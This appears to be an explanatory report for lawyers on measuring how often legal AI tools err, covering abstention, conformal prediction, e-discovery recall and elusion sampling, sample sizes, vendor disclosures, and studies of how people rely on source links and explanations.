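A tool can also signal doubt by abstaining, either by declining to answer or by saying that it lacks the information. *Commit or Abstain?* tested this with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model had to choose, from a list of five, the holding for which the court cited it. In 1,670 of the passages, a similar holding from another case replaced the right one, so the correct answer was a sixth option, "none".

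The six chat models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 passages. Jev did so in 30%, the lowest rate of any model, but it also abstained on 26% of the passages that did have a correct holding, compared with at most 8% for any chat model. A lawyer who used Jev would see fewer wrong holdings but do more unnecessary research.

Models may do better when the evidence is missing and no similar holding has replaced it. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on questions about statutes, GPT-4o recognized 72% of the time that its documents didn't contain enough evidence. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarizes research in which large models tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when they had too little information.

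The wording of the task matters too. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave models tax problems and changed some of the facts. The models abstained when a fact was missing. When two facts contradicted each other, the models calculated the tax without flagging the contradiction 63% to 76% of the time. When asked to look for missing or contradictory facts, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. A lawyer can therefore ask the tool, in a separate request, whether the facts she has supplied are complete and consistent.

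Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily teach it to abstain. *Solving versus Verifying* reports that such training made abstention 24% worse on average in *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tested 20 models on unanswerable questions. The reasoning models in the life expectancy test had better confidence scores than the others, so a tool could get better at stating its confidence and still answer questions it should decline.

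Even the right time for a model to abstain can be debatable. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes training data for teaching models when to answer. One question in the data is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. Under the retrieved passage, the court may excuse a juror who can't consider the case impartially. The preferred answer begins "No" and explains that the passage doesn't require the judge to excuse the juror, while the less preferred answer says that the information is insufficient. But the passage alone can't support "No", because another statute or a later case could require it, so a careful lawyer would want only the explanation.

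### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past questions to set a limit on errors, even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. For example, a firm that wants a 90% guarantee could use it when a model has to choose a holding from a list.

1. The firm collects 99 questions with known answers. For each, it records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high number means that the model gave the right answer a low probability.
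2. It sorts the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the threshold.
3. For a new question, the software calculates the same number for every option and keeps the options at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. When only one option remains, the tool can give it as the answer. When two or more remain, it can pass the question to a lawyer.

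The remaining options will include the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the number for the new question's right answer is ranked with the old numbers, it is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places, and 90 of those are within the threshold. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model will leave more options.

The guarantee requires the new question to come from the same pool as the old ones, so that their order carries no information, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) proves the guarantee under the slightly stronger assumption that all the questions are independent samples from one unchanging source.

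The 90% is also an average over many questions. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out that it gives no direct assurance about any particular answer. It also isn't guaranteed to hold among the questions where only one option remains, which are the ones the tool would answer by itself.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested predictions of whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 cases. The basic method, which aimed to include the right outcome in 95% of cases, left only one outcome in 29% of them, and just 86% of those predictions were right. When the method left both outcomes, the right one was always included, so all the errors fell in the cases with one. Predicting a violation every time would have given the right answer in 90% of the 1,000 cases.

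Saka then set stricter thresholds to control the error rate among the cases the software decided. Accuracy in those cases rose to 97%, but the software decided only 14% of the total. Out of 1,000 cases, it would decide about 140, get four or five of those wrong, and leave about 860 for a person to review. The guarantee also failed for the rarer outcome, "no violation", because there were too few such cases to set a reliable threshold. When Saka repeatedly split the cases at random, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them, the error rate for that outcome exceeded the limit 46% of the time.

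When a tool comes with a guaranteed limit on its error rate, a lawyer should check whether that rate is a share of all questions asked or only of those the tool answered. Suppose a tool answers ten of 100 questions and gets five wrong. It gave wrong answers to only 5% of the questions, but half of its answers were wrong. Some methods limit the first rate, while *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents one that limits the second, which is the rate that matters to someone reading an answer.

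Free text is harder to handle than a list of options because the right answer may not be among those the model writes, in which case no threshold can include it. Some methods address this by accepting any answer close enough in meaning to the right one. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that this can count incomplete or misleading responses as correct. In law, an answer that states a rule but leaves out its exception could easily be accepted.

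### Why legal answers are hard to score

To measure calibration, a tester has to decide which answers are right, but a contested question may not have a right answer yet. If a tool is 70% confident that *Kontrick* applies to a different bankruptcy deadline, the score could mean a 70% chance that it has described the existing cases accurately, or a 70% chance that a court would agree. The tester can grade the first claim now but has to wait for a ruling to grade the second. The statement that courts disagree could deserve a score of 95%, even if nobody can predict who will win.

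The law can also change after a tool is tested. On the gun question from the Stanford study, an answer that followed the Fifth Circuit's ruling was right at the start of June 2024 and wrong by the end of the month. A tool that relied on old data could have shown the same 90% confidence on both dates. Changes like this break exchangeability, so a conformal guarantee also fails, and the software has no automatic way to detect this.

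Moving to a new jurisdiction causes a similar problem. The tools in the Vals AI test did worse on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. If a tool's confidence didn't fall as far as its accuracy, its scores would be too high on these questions, even if they were well calibrated on single-state ones.

Saka's study includes an extreme example of what can happen when the mix of cases changes. In one version of the system, Claude Opus 4.8 rated how strongly each paragraph of the facts pointed to a violation, and formulas then combined the ratings. One formula assumed that 90% of cases were violations, as in the training data, but only half of the test cases were. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46, compared with 0.16 for the model's own overall estimate.

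In one of these cases, national courts had refused to hear a man's claim to be a child's father because he brought it too late. The model gave a 70% probability of a violation, and the Court had found one. The formula turned the model's paragraph ratings into a probability of 12%. It counted a paragraph rated 0.70 as evidence against a violation because 0.70 was below its starting probability of 90%. A simple average of the ratings would have given 79%. Combining many signals does not necessarily produce a better score than using one.

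A legal answer usually makes many claims, so it can be likely to contain an error even when each claim is likely to be right. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. For a 90% chance that the whole answer is right, each claim would need a score of about 99.5%.

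Errors may cluster, as when one misread case makes several claims wrong. More answers will then be entirely right, but the average will still be one wrong claim per answer. Confidence scores could help a lawyer find the wrong claims only if each claim had its own score.

### Using a score to decide what to check first

Despite these criticisms, a confidence score can help a lawyer decide which answers to check first if it tends to be lower for wrong answers, even if it isn't an exact probability. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the tool was overconfident, but 16 of its 28 mistakes were among the 40 answers marked 60%. A lawyer with time to check 40 answers would find about 11 mistakes if she chose at random and 16 if she started with the lowest scores, though she would still miss the 12 mistakes marked 90%.

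Decision models did fairly well at this kind of ranking in *Commit or Abstain?*. The probability they gave to "none" distinguished passages that had a correct holding from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A firm could choose how high this probability must be before a person reviews the answer.

Requiring two models to agree also reduced wrong answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding for 18.4% of the passages. When the test accepted its answer only if Perplexity's decision model chose the same one, that figure fell to 9.4%. But the share of passages sent to a person even though the correct holding was among the choices rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added only about 1% to the cost, so this looks worthwhile for most legal work.

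Saka gives a rule for where to draw the line. It makes sense to skip a check only when:

confidence > 1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of an error)

If a wrong citation costs 20 times as much as checking it, the threshold for skipping the check is 95%. At 100 times, it is 99%. Unlike ranking, this rule requires a calibrated score. It also requires an estimate of the costs, and *Commit or Abstain?* reports finding none for legal research. For court filings, *Park* requires lawyers to read the authorities they cite, so a score can change only the order in which they read them.

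Ranking answers by confidence score fails if the tool's mistakes score as high as its correct answers. In the Indian test, a lawyer who checked Meta AI's lowest-scored answers first would have found no errors until she reached those marked 9.

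## How can a lawyer find out how often a tool is wrong?

A lawyer can check a random sample of a tool's output and count the errors. Lawyers have long done this in document review for lawsuits, where courts accept the results. Sampling can also work for drafted answers if the tool does the same kind of task many times. But drafts take longer to check, a small trial proves less than it seems to, and a product update can make the result out of date.

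### Estimating what a document review missed

In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company may have to search millions of emails, so lawyers use software to sort them, a practice called technology-assisted review (TAR). Older TAR tools learn from documents that lawyers have labeled. Newer ones give each document to a language model with written instructions on what counts as relevant.

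The main measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the tool finds. To count the relevant ones it missed, lawyers would have to read everything it rejected, so they read a sample instead.

Suppose a tool selects 20,000 of 100,000 documents, and lawyers read all 20,000 and find 16,000 relevant. They then read a random sample of 1,500 from the 80,000 rejected documents and find 30 relevant.

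1. The share of rejected documents that are relevant, called elusion, is 30 ÷ 1,500 = 2%.
2. The tool therefore missed about 2% × 80,000 = 1,600 relevant documents.
3. Recall is 16,000 ÷ (16,000 + 1,600), or about 91%.

Another sample might have contained 25 or 35 relevant documents. Allowing for chance at the usual 95% confidence level, elusion is between about 1.4% and 2.8%, and recall is between 88% and 94%.

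An elusion rate of 2% does not mean that recall is 98%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), give an example in which only 2% of 500,000 documents are relevant. A sample of 1,500 rejected documents contains ten relevant ones, so elusion is just 0.67%. But the rejected pile is so large that this amounts to about 3,300 missed documents out of 10,000. Estimated recall is 67%, and it could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. (Three of the five authors work at Relativity, which sells review software, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the product.)

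The estimate also depends on how accurately people label the sample. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first label the documents without knowing what the tool decided. According to *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), recall estimates are valid only if relevance is judged independently, which seldom happens in litigation. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the rejected documents can overestimate recall. In the example above, the lawyers should also recheck some of the 20,000 documents they read for labeling errors.

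Without checking a sample, lawyers can badly misjudge how many of the relevant documents they have found. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when the searches had actually found about 20%.

### What courts accept and what review tools report

Courts have not set a fixed target for recall. Ahmadia and colleagues call a 75% or 80% threshold a misconception, because the effort has to be proportional to the case. Twigger says in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a podcast for litigators, that lawyers have generally been able to defend recall of 70% to 80%.

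How much the other side learns about a review depends largely on what the parties have agreed. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (June 2026), LinkedIn used aiR, Relativity's language-model review tool. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, treated it as a form of TAR, with no special rules. She refused the plaintiffs' request for elusion estimates because LinkedIn had already disclosed what the order on electronic documents required and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific problem. The only deficiency they pointed to, she wrote, was the size of the collection, 204,444 documents (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery*, 2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that the order sets no precedent.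 The order also doesn't show how accurate aiR was, since the plaintiffs never got the estimates.

A week later, the parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case in the same district, agreed to disclose far more. A party that uses AI to decide which documents to hand over must identify the model and its version, share its prompts, and report recall and precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant). It must also check a sample of the rejected documents large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points, which takes up to about 2,400 documents, compared with 385 for the more common margin of five points. If elusion exceeds 3%, the parties must meet and correct the problem.

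The 3% limit is less strict than it sounds, because a tool that rejected every document would meet it if only 3% of the collection were relevant. That tool's recall would be zero, so recall is the more useful of the two figures.

Other courts have pushed parties to measure their results. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* reports that the court in *Andersen v. Stability AI* told the parties their agreement should "meaningfully address validation". In a 2023 patent case described by the law firm Sidley, an agreed order required a company to redo part of its production and test elusion.

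Published results for language-model review tools need careful reading. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared Relativity's aiR with an older Relativity tool on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation, and measured both against an expert's labels on a random sample of 1,000. aiR had 88% recall, while the older tool, working with a 24-person review team, had 64%. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* predicted that vendors would soon use these numbers in their sales presentations. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* does promote the study, and its headline claim is a 98% reduction in review hours.

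*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzes the data and concludes that the two recall figures are not comparable. The 64% counts only documents that the older tool selected and junior lawyers then marked relevant, but nobody filtered aiR's selection this way.

| | Recall of the tool's own selection | Recall after the junior lawyers' filter |
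|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older tool | 97.2% | 64% |

The older tool's 97.2% is less impressive because the tool selected about three-quarters of the collection. But when Cormack and Grossman compared the tools at the same number of selected documents, the differences were within the sampling error. Cormack and Grossman are not neutral either, since they developed two other methods that did well in their analysis.

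Their paper shows how uncertain a single recall figure can be. The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so aiR's true recall could be anywhere from 78% to 94%. Its precision was 29%, so about seven in ten of the documents it selected were irrelevant. The expert and the junior lawyers also often disagreed about which documents were relevant. Of the documents that at least one of them marked relevant, both marked only about a third. A recall of 88% therefore means that the tool found 88% of what this expert considered relevant.

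### What New York's rules ask for

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, considers document review the one area of legal AI with good evidence. The tool sorts a fixed set of documents, a person can determine the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. A drafted brief, by contrast, is slow to check, is not quite like any other document, and fails if it contains a single invented citation, even if its other 39 citations are perfect.

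Experts disagree about relevance too, so the contrast is slightly too sharp. There were also good methods but no approved products. Grossman and Cormack (2021) noted in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that no organization certified review tools or ways of testing them at the time. Lawyers had to measure each review separately.

Williams examined ten sets of rules, reports and training materials that guide New York's lawyers and courts, and found that they repeatedly call for evidence that doesn't exist for drafting and research tools. Training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate". A guide for legal aid organizations tells them to define measures of success, including error rates. The state bar's ethics guidelines acknowledge that independent studies and benchmarks are not available, but still tell lawyers to vet tools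 for reliability.

Some error rates exist, such as those from the Stanford test. Williams objects that the studies behind them cover a few tools at one point in time and use methods too different to compare. They also don't assess how serious the errors are or how likely a reader is to catch them.

Williams argues that institutions require training, checklists, written policies and human review in place of this evidence. These are all easy to document. For example, when the New York court system's technology division approves a product for court staff, it confirms that the product is safe to run, but not that it suits any particular legal task.

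Another of Williams's examples is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a federal case in Mississippi. A law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams says the policy required verification but didn't specify how much. This is a weak example, because a lawyer who didn't follow the policy would probably not have acted differently if it had included an error rate. The lack of evidence about error rates matters more when the rules let a lawyer decide, for example, whether to check all 500 contract summaries or only 50.

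Williams sets out 15 requirements for a system that could supply the evidence. The most important for a law firm are these:

- **Failure rates by task.** A tool needs separate measured rates for invented citations, misquotations, misstated holdings and so on, because one overall figure can't tell a lawyer what to check.
- **Tests on the firm's own files.** A public benchmark may contain clean, short texts, while the firm's records may be 500-page scans. Williams wants software that lets a firm run standard tests on its own documents without exposing client information.
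- **Results tied to the tool's version and the type of work.** Each result should come with the version, task, jurisdiction and kind of document it applies to.
- **Reference answers.** Someone has to establish what a correct output looks like, and different groups of lawyers may need different standards.

### Can lawyers sample generated documents?

Williams also writes that for generated documents, "statistical methods do not apply", and that a judgment about one output does not generalize. The second claim is right, because a lawyer who checks one memo and finds it sound has learned very little about the next. Likewise, she can't conclude from a low error rate that the brief on her desk is free of errors.

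But a firm can treat all the outputs of one repeated task as the population, such as the 2,000 lease summaries that a tool writes in a year, rather than treating each document as its own population. It can then estimate the error rate for the task from a random sample of those summaries, even though no two leases are the same. The Stanford and Vals AI tests did something similar with research questions. Williams's own first requirement, a measured failure rate for each task, depends on being able to apply statistics to generated documents.

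*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) shows how this can work with text that a machine has altered. It concerns race-blind charging, in which prosecutors read a version of the case file that software has stripped of clues to race. A language model checked 4,879 documents for names, physical descriptions and other clues, both before and after redaction. The researchers then drew a random sample of 103 for a person to check. They sampled short documents at a higher rate than long ones, and corrected for this by counting each short document in the sample as about 26 and each long one as about 140.

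They also combined the human labels with the model's assessments of all the documents. A law firm could do the same to save time. Suppose software grades 1,000 contract summaries and marks 8% of them wrong. A lawyer rechecks a random 100 and finds 11 wrong, where the software had marked seven. The software's rate was four percentage points too low in the sample, so adding four points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 12% for all 1,000.

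Redaction is easier to grade than legal research, because the checker can see in the original file what the software should have removed. Omissions in a research memo take much more work to find, but the firm only has to look for them in the sample. It could also test the tool on questions its lawyers have already researched thoroughly, as long as it checks that the law hasn't changed since.

Sampling works best for routine, high-volume tasks. A firm that writes three appellate briefs a year on unrelated subjects won't have enough similar outputs for a useful estimate of the tool's error rate.

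### What 60 correct outputs prove

If a firm tests a tool on 60 randomly chosen contracts and finds no errors in its summaries, the true error rate could still be almost 5%.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 60 outputs is (1 − p)^60. That chance is 55% at an error rate of 1% and 30% at 2%, so a perfect score can't rule out either rate. At an error rate of about 5%, the chance falls below one in 20, which is the usual statistical standard for ruling a rate out.

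Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of outputs checked. For 60 outputs, the result is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. The table gives the exact figures.

| Outputs checked, with no errors | Highest error rate the trial can't rule out | Errors per 1,000 outputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 72 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 20 |
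| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |

Even one error in 60 outputs weakens the result considerably, because it is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7.7%. The ABA's ethics opinion allows a firm to check less if its own testing went well. A firm that wants to do this should therefore first decide what error rate it could accept, then work out how many outputs it needs to test.

The table also assumes that the trial was a fair one, which is easy to get wrong:

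- **The sample has to be random.** If the firm tests the tool on its tidiest contracts, the result applies to tidy contracts.
- **The checker has to notice the errors.** If she catches only 80% of them, a perfect score on 60 outputs can't rule out a rate of about 6%.
- **The outputs have to be independent.** Three hundred citations from 15 memos are not 300 separate trials, because one misunderstood question can spoil every citation in a memo.
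- **The firm can't tune the tool on the test.** If it rewrites its prompt until the 60 outputs come out right, it needs fresh ones to measure the error rate.

Checking 300 outputs at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. A large firm might spend that much time on a tool it uses every day, but a legal aid office probably can't. This supports Williams's complaint that the rules leave testing to the people least able to do it. It is also a good reason to share the work. Five offices that used the same version of a tool for the same task could check 60 outputs each and combine the results.

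### Why updates make a test out of date

A test measures only the version of the tool in use at the time. According to Steptoe's column on CoCounsel, the product began on OpenAI's GPT-4 and now runs on Anthropic's Claude, and the vendor chooses the model. A firm that tested CoCounsel before the switch tested a different model from the one the product uses now.

Smaller changes can also matter, such as rewriting the tool's standing instructions, changing how it ranks search results or adding documents to the collection. Williams cites research suggesting that a model's performance can change even when its name and version stay the same. Twigger points out that AI tools often prompt users to relaunch them almost daily, and users can't tell whether a relaunch brings a new model.

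Updates don't always improve a tool. Newer ChatGPT models, for example, invented more citations than earlier ones. A change in the law can also make a test out of date, even if the tool stays the same.

Ahmadia and colleagues advise that a new test may be necessary when the model, the prompt or the kind of document changes. A law firm can do this with the least work by keeping a set of test questions with reference answers and rerunning them after each update. Lawyers then need to look closely only at the answers that changed.

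A small set of questions will detect only large changes, however. Suppose a tool makes no errors on 60 questions before an update and three afterward. Even if the update made no difference, three errors occurring at random across the two rounds would all fall in the second about one time in eight. The firm has reason to test more, but not yet to conclude that the tool got worse.

### What vendors disclose and what buyers could request

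Makers of document review software give customers some ways to measure errors themselves. Reveal's help page *Evaluate Classifier* explains how to run an elusion test in Reveal's software, and Relativity publishes a guide to how its software calculates elusion and other statistics. Customers supply the human judgments, so the results apply to their own documents.

Vendors of research and drafting tools have tended to publish claims about their own tests, such as Paxton's average accuracy figure. A lawyer can't tell from an average how often the current product misses a controlling case in her state.

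The table compares some of what vendors offer with what a buyer could request. The examples come from a few products, and other vendors may disclose more.

| Subject | Example of what a vendor offers | What a buyer could request |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Paxton's average accuracy on questions from the Stanford test | Error counts by task and jurisdiction, with the questions, the grading rules and the product version |
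| Search logs | Thomson Reuters' log of questions explored and sources consulted | The exact searches, any filters, and the documents the tool found but did not use |
| Coverage gaps | LexisNexis' flag on citations it cannot link | A list of missing courts, years and document types, and how long new decisions take to appear |
| Version history | Thomson Reuters' monthly release notes | The date of every change to the model, the standing instructions or the search system, with test results before and after |

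Test results can help a firm decide whether to buy the tool. A search log can help a lawyer find out why one answer went wrong, but it can't provide an error rate. A list of coverage gaps shows her where she must search elsewhere. The firm can use the version history to decide when to repeat its own tests.

A law firm has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* asked for figures that no order entitled them to, and they received none. The parties in *James* had written their demands into an agreement. A law firm could ask for similar terms, such as requiring the vendor to identify the model and give notice of changes.

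Vendors may object that their instructions to the model are trade secrets. According to Twigger, the *James* agreement allows a party to withhold a genuinely proprietary prompt, but the party must record that the prompt exists and let the other side's lawyers inspect it in confidence. A vendor could likewise let a buyer's technical adviser inspect its instructions in confidence and see whether an update had changed them.

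## How do people act on source links, explanations and confidence scores?

People often accept an AI answer without opening its sources. In a large experiment with members of the public, source links helped people reject wrong answers, but most participants never opened one. Written explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. There is much less evidence about lawyers, and most of it comes from surveys, interviews and court cases in which checking failed.

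### Appropriate reliance and its two rates

Appropriate reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams takes the idea from research on how people work with automation in settings such as cockpits and clinics. That research distinguishes trust, which is an attitude toward a tool, from reliance, which is acting on what the tool produces. A lawyer might distrust a tool and still file what it wrote to meet a deadline. Williams points out that lawyers' professional duties concern reliance, because the law regulates conduct rather than attitudes.

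Researchers measure appropriate reliance by the share of correct outputs that people accept and the share of wrong outputs that they reject. Suppose a tool gives a lawyer 90 good citations and ten bad ones. She keeps 88 of the good ones and removes six of the bad ones, so her rates are 98% and 60%. A lawyer who kept all 100 would have rates of 100% and 0%, even though 90% of her citations would be good.

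These rates measure the lawyer much as they would a citation checker. Her recall is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and her false positive rate is the share of correct outputs she rejects. If she rejects many correct outputs, she loses the time the tool was supposed to save.

### An experiment with eight kinds of answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question came with a response presented as coming from "Theta", a prototype AI system. The researchers had prepared these responses in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity so that they could control what each one contained.

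Four of the eight responses were right and four were wrong. In each group of four, one response gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added three source links, and one added both. Every participant saw all eight kinds, matched to the questions at random. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web. Nobody told them during the test whether they or Theta were right.

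An "explanation" here was a paragraph of detail supporting the answer. It did not necessarily describe how the model had reached that answer.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average time on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 min | 0.89 min |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.08 min | 1.05 min |
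| Source links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.24 min | 1.39 min |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.30 min | 1.44 min |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When there were no links, participants rated how well a response with an explanation justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so they could hardly tell good explanations from bad. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, from about 65% with nothing attached to 28% with an explanation.

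Source links made participants somewhat more likely to accept right answers and clearly more likely to reject wrong ones. The difference in effect between right and wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). With links, participants also spent about 30 seconds longer on a wrong answer and 11 seconds longer on a right one. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people found a conflict between the answer and the source and took time to resolve it. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it.

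When a wrong answer had both links and an explanation, most of the benefit of the links disappeared. Participants rejected 23.1% of these answers, barely more than when the answer had neither.

The rejection rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. When Theta gave only an answer, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so the wrong ones must have sounded more plausible. People would probably reject more wrong answers on a subject they know. A lawyer can therefore learn more from the differences between the rows than from the percentages.

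It is also hard to say which row is best. Theta was right half the time, which is worse than most tools. If the rates in the table stayed the same for a tool that was right 80% of the time, people would reach the right answer 65% of the time with links alone and 69% with links and an explanation. People do better with both than with links alone once the tool is right more than about 57% of the time. But they would accept about 14 out of 20 wrong answers with links alone and 15 with both. A lawyer who worries mainly about errors reaching a court might prefer links alone, though the difference is small.

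### Who opened the links?

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Only 45 opened at least one link all four times links were available. Participants opened a link for 26% of the responses that included links.

The rate was much higher, 64%, in a smaller study in which Kim and colleagues watched people on video calls as they used ChatGPT and thought aloud. People may check more when someone is watching, so a law firm that observes its lawyers during a trial of a new tool could overestimate how often they will open sources when working alone.

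In the main experiment, people who opened a link rejected 37.0% of wrong answers and spent 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 24.2% and 1.08 minutes for people who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to open the links, so some of this difference may be because careful people open more links.

Even after opening a source, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The sources were all real, relevant and mostly accurate, so poor sources don't explain this. Some participants may have opened a page without finding the sentence they needed, or read it and not noticed that it contradicted the answer. So a record that a lawyer opened a link is weak evidence that she checked the answer.

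People who ignored the links rejected 24.2% of wrong answers, compared with 19.5% when there were no links, so opening the links doesn't fully account for their benefit. Seeing the links may have encouraged some people to think harder, or the website names may have helped. The difference could also be partly chance.

People who don't open links can still take them as a sign of quality. Several participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible because it had sources, and 29 said they went against Theta because sources were missing. When Theta's answer was wrong, participants' confidence in their own final answer was higher with links than without (5.43 versus 4.92 on a seven-point scale), although they were also right more often. Someone who doesn't open a misgrounded citation would give it as much credit as a good one. Kim and colleagues didn't test bad sources, but they warn that these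 could make reliance worse.

### Contradictions and follow-up questions

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

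Contradictions therefore seem to help people notice errors, but the evidence is limited. The researchers found these contradictions in the AI's output rather than planting them, so something else about those three questions could explain the difference. The explanations were also short and didn't require special knowledge. Legal answers are often longer, and a contradiction between two legal rules is harder to see than one between two population figures.

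The think-aloud study tested whether people could find errors by questioning ChatGPT. Sixteen people answered three questions each, including whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first response in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and nine of the 13 where it was wrong.

Participants then retried the same questions with prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that a lawyer can check an answer by challenging the tool that wrote it.

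Opening sources worked better. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases.

At least nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses gave a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. One of them said that a citation was a kind of explanation, because it implied that the information came from that source. The research on faithfulness shows that a correct citation doesn't establish where the information came from. Three participants, who all knew a lot about language models, strongly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it reached its answers.

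### When the tool displays its confidence

Kim and colleagues didn't include confidence scores in their experiment, but they summarize earlier research on highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer and adding phrases that express uncertainty. Only some versions of these methods helped people rely on the AI appropriately. In one of the earlier experiments, which used an AI search tool, participants rarely opened the source links.

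Even a confidence score that is usually lower for wrong answers helps only if the lawyer checks low-scoring answers more carefully. Meta AI's scores were not usually lower for wrong answers in the test on Indian contract law.

The effect of a confidence score also depends on what the lawyer would have done without it. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the scores helped a lawyer who had time to check only 40. But if she would otherwise have checked all 100, and skips those marked 90% because of the scores, she misses 12 mistakes she could have caught. An experiment on confidence scores therefore needs to measure how much people check as well as which answers they choose to check.

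Without a confidence score, people still judge an answer's reliability by how it is written. In the experiment with Theta, an explanation raised participants' confidence after a wrong answer from 4.92 to 5.47, although the AI gave no confidence score.

### Trials, interviews and surveys with legal users

Randomized trials are the strongest kind of evidence about legal users. In the trial of Vincent AI described earlier, the law students who used an OpenAI model without retrieval left at least some of its errors in their work. Those who used Vincent did about as well as those without AI. But the trial measured only the finished work, so we can't tell whether Vincent made few errors or made many and the students caught most of them. The trial therefore doesn't provide either of the two rates of appropriate reliance.

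Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people with experience in public defense, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford one. They wanted mandatory human verification and limits on overreliance. They thought AI was most promising for going through large amounts of evidence, such as recordings. They saw a narrower role for it in legal research, where they thought strict manual checking was necessary.

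Most of the 17 participants (59%) had never used AI professionally, so they were largely describing how people should check its output rather than how they do. The researchers contacted more than 150 lawyers individually, but few responded, partly because many public defenders' offices don't let staff accept payment. Six of the participants were law professors.

Some of the lawyers interviewed lack the means to check the output of AI tools. One, a private lawyer who takes on public defense work, can't afford Westlaw and relies on the free database that comes with Washington State Bar membership. Another complained that training on AI concentrates on its dangers and doesn't teach good practice.

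John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India about how often they check AI citations against a legal database or reporter. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times gave themselves an average score of 4.2 out of 5 for checking, compared with 2.8 among those who had never come across one.

John and colleagues suggest that people may learn to check after being fooled. It is just as plausible that students who check more citations find more fakes, since those who never check may have used several without knowing. The students answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't show which came first. The scores are also the students' own estimates, and the sample consisted of volunteers the researchers could reach, not a random selection of Indian law students.

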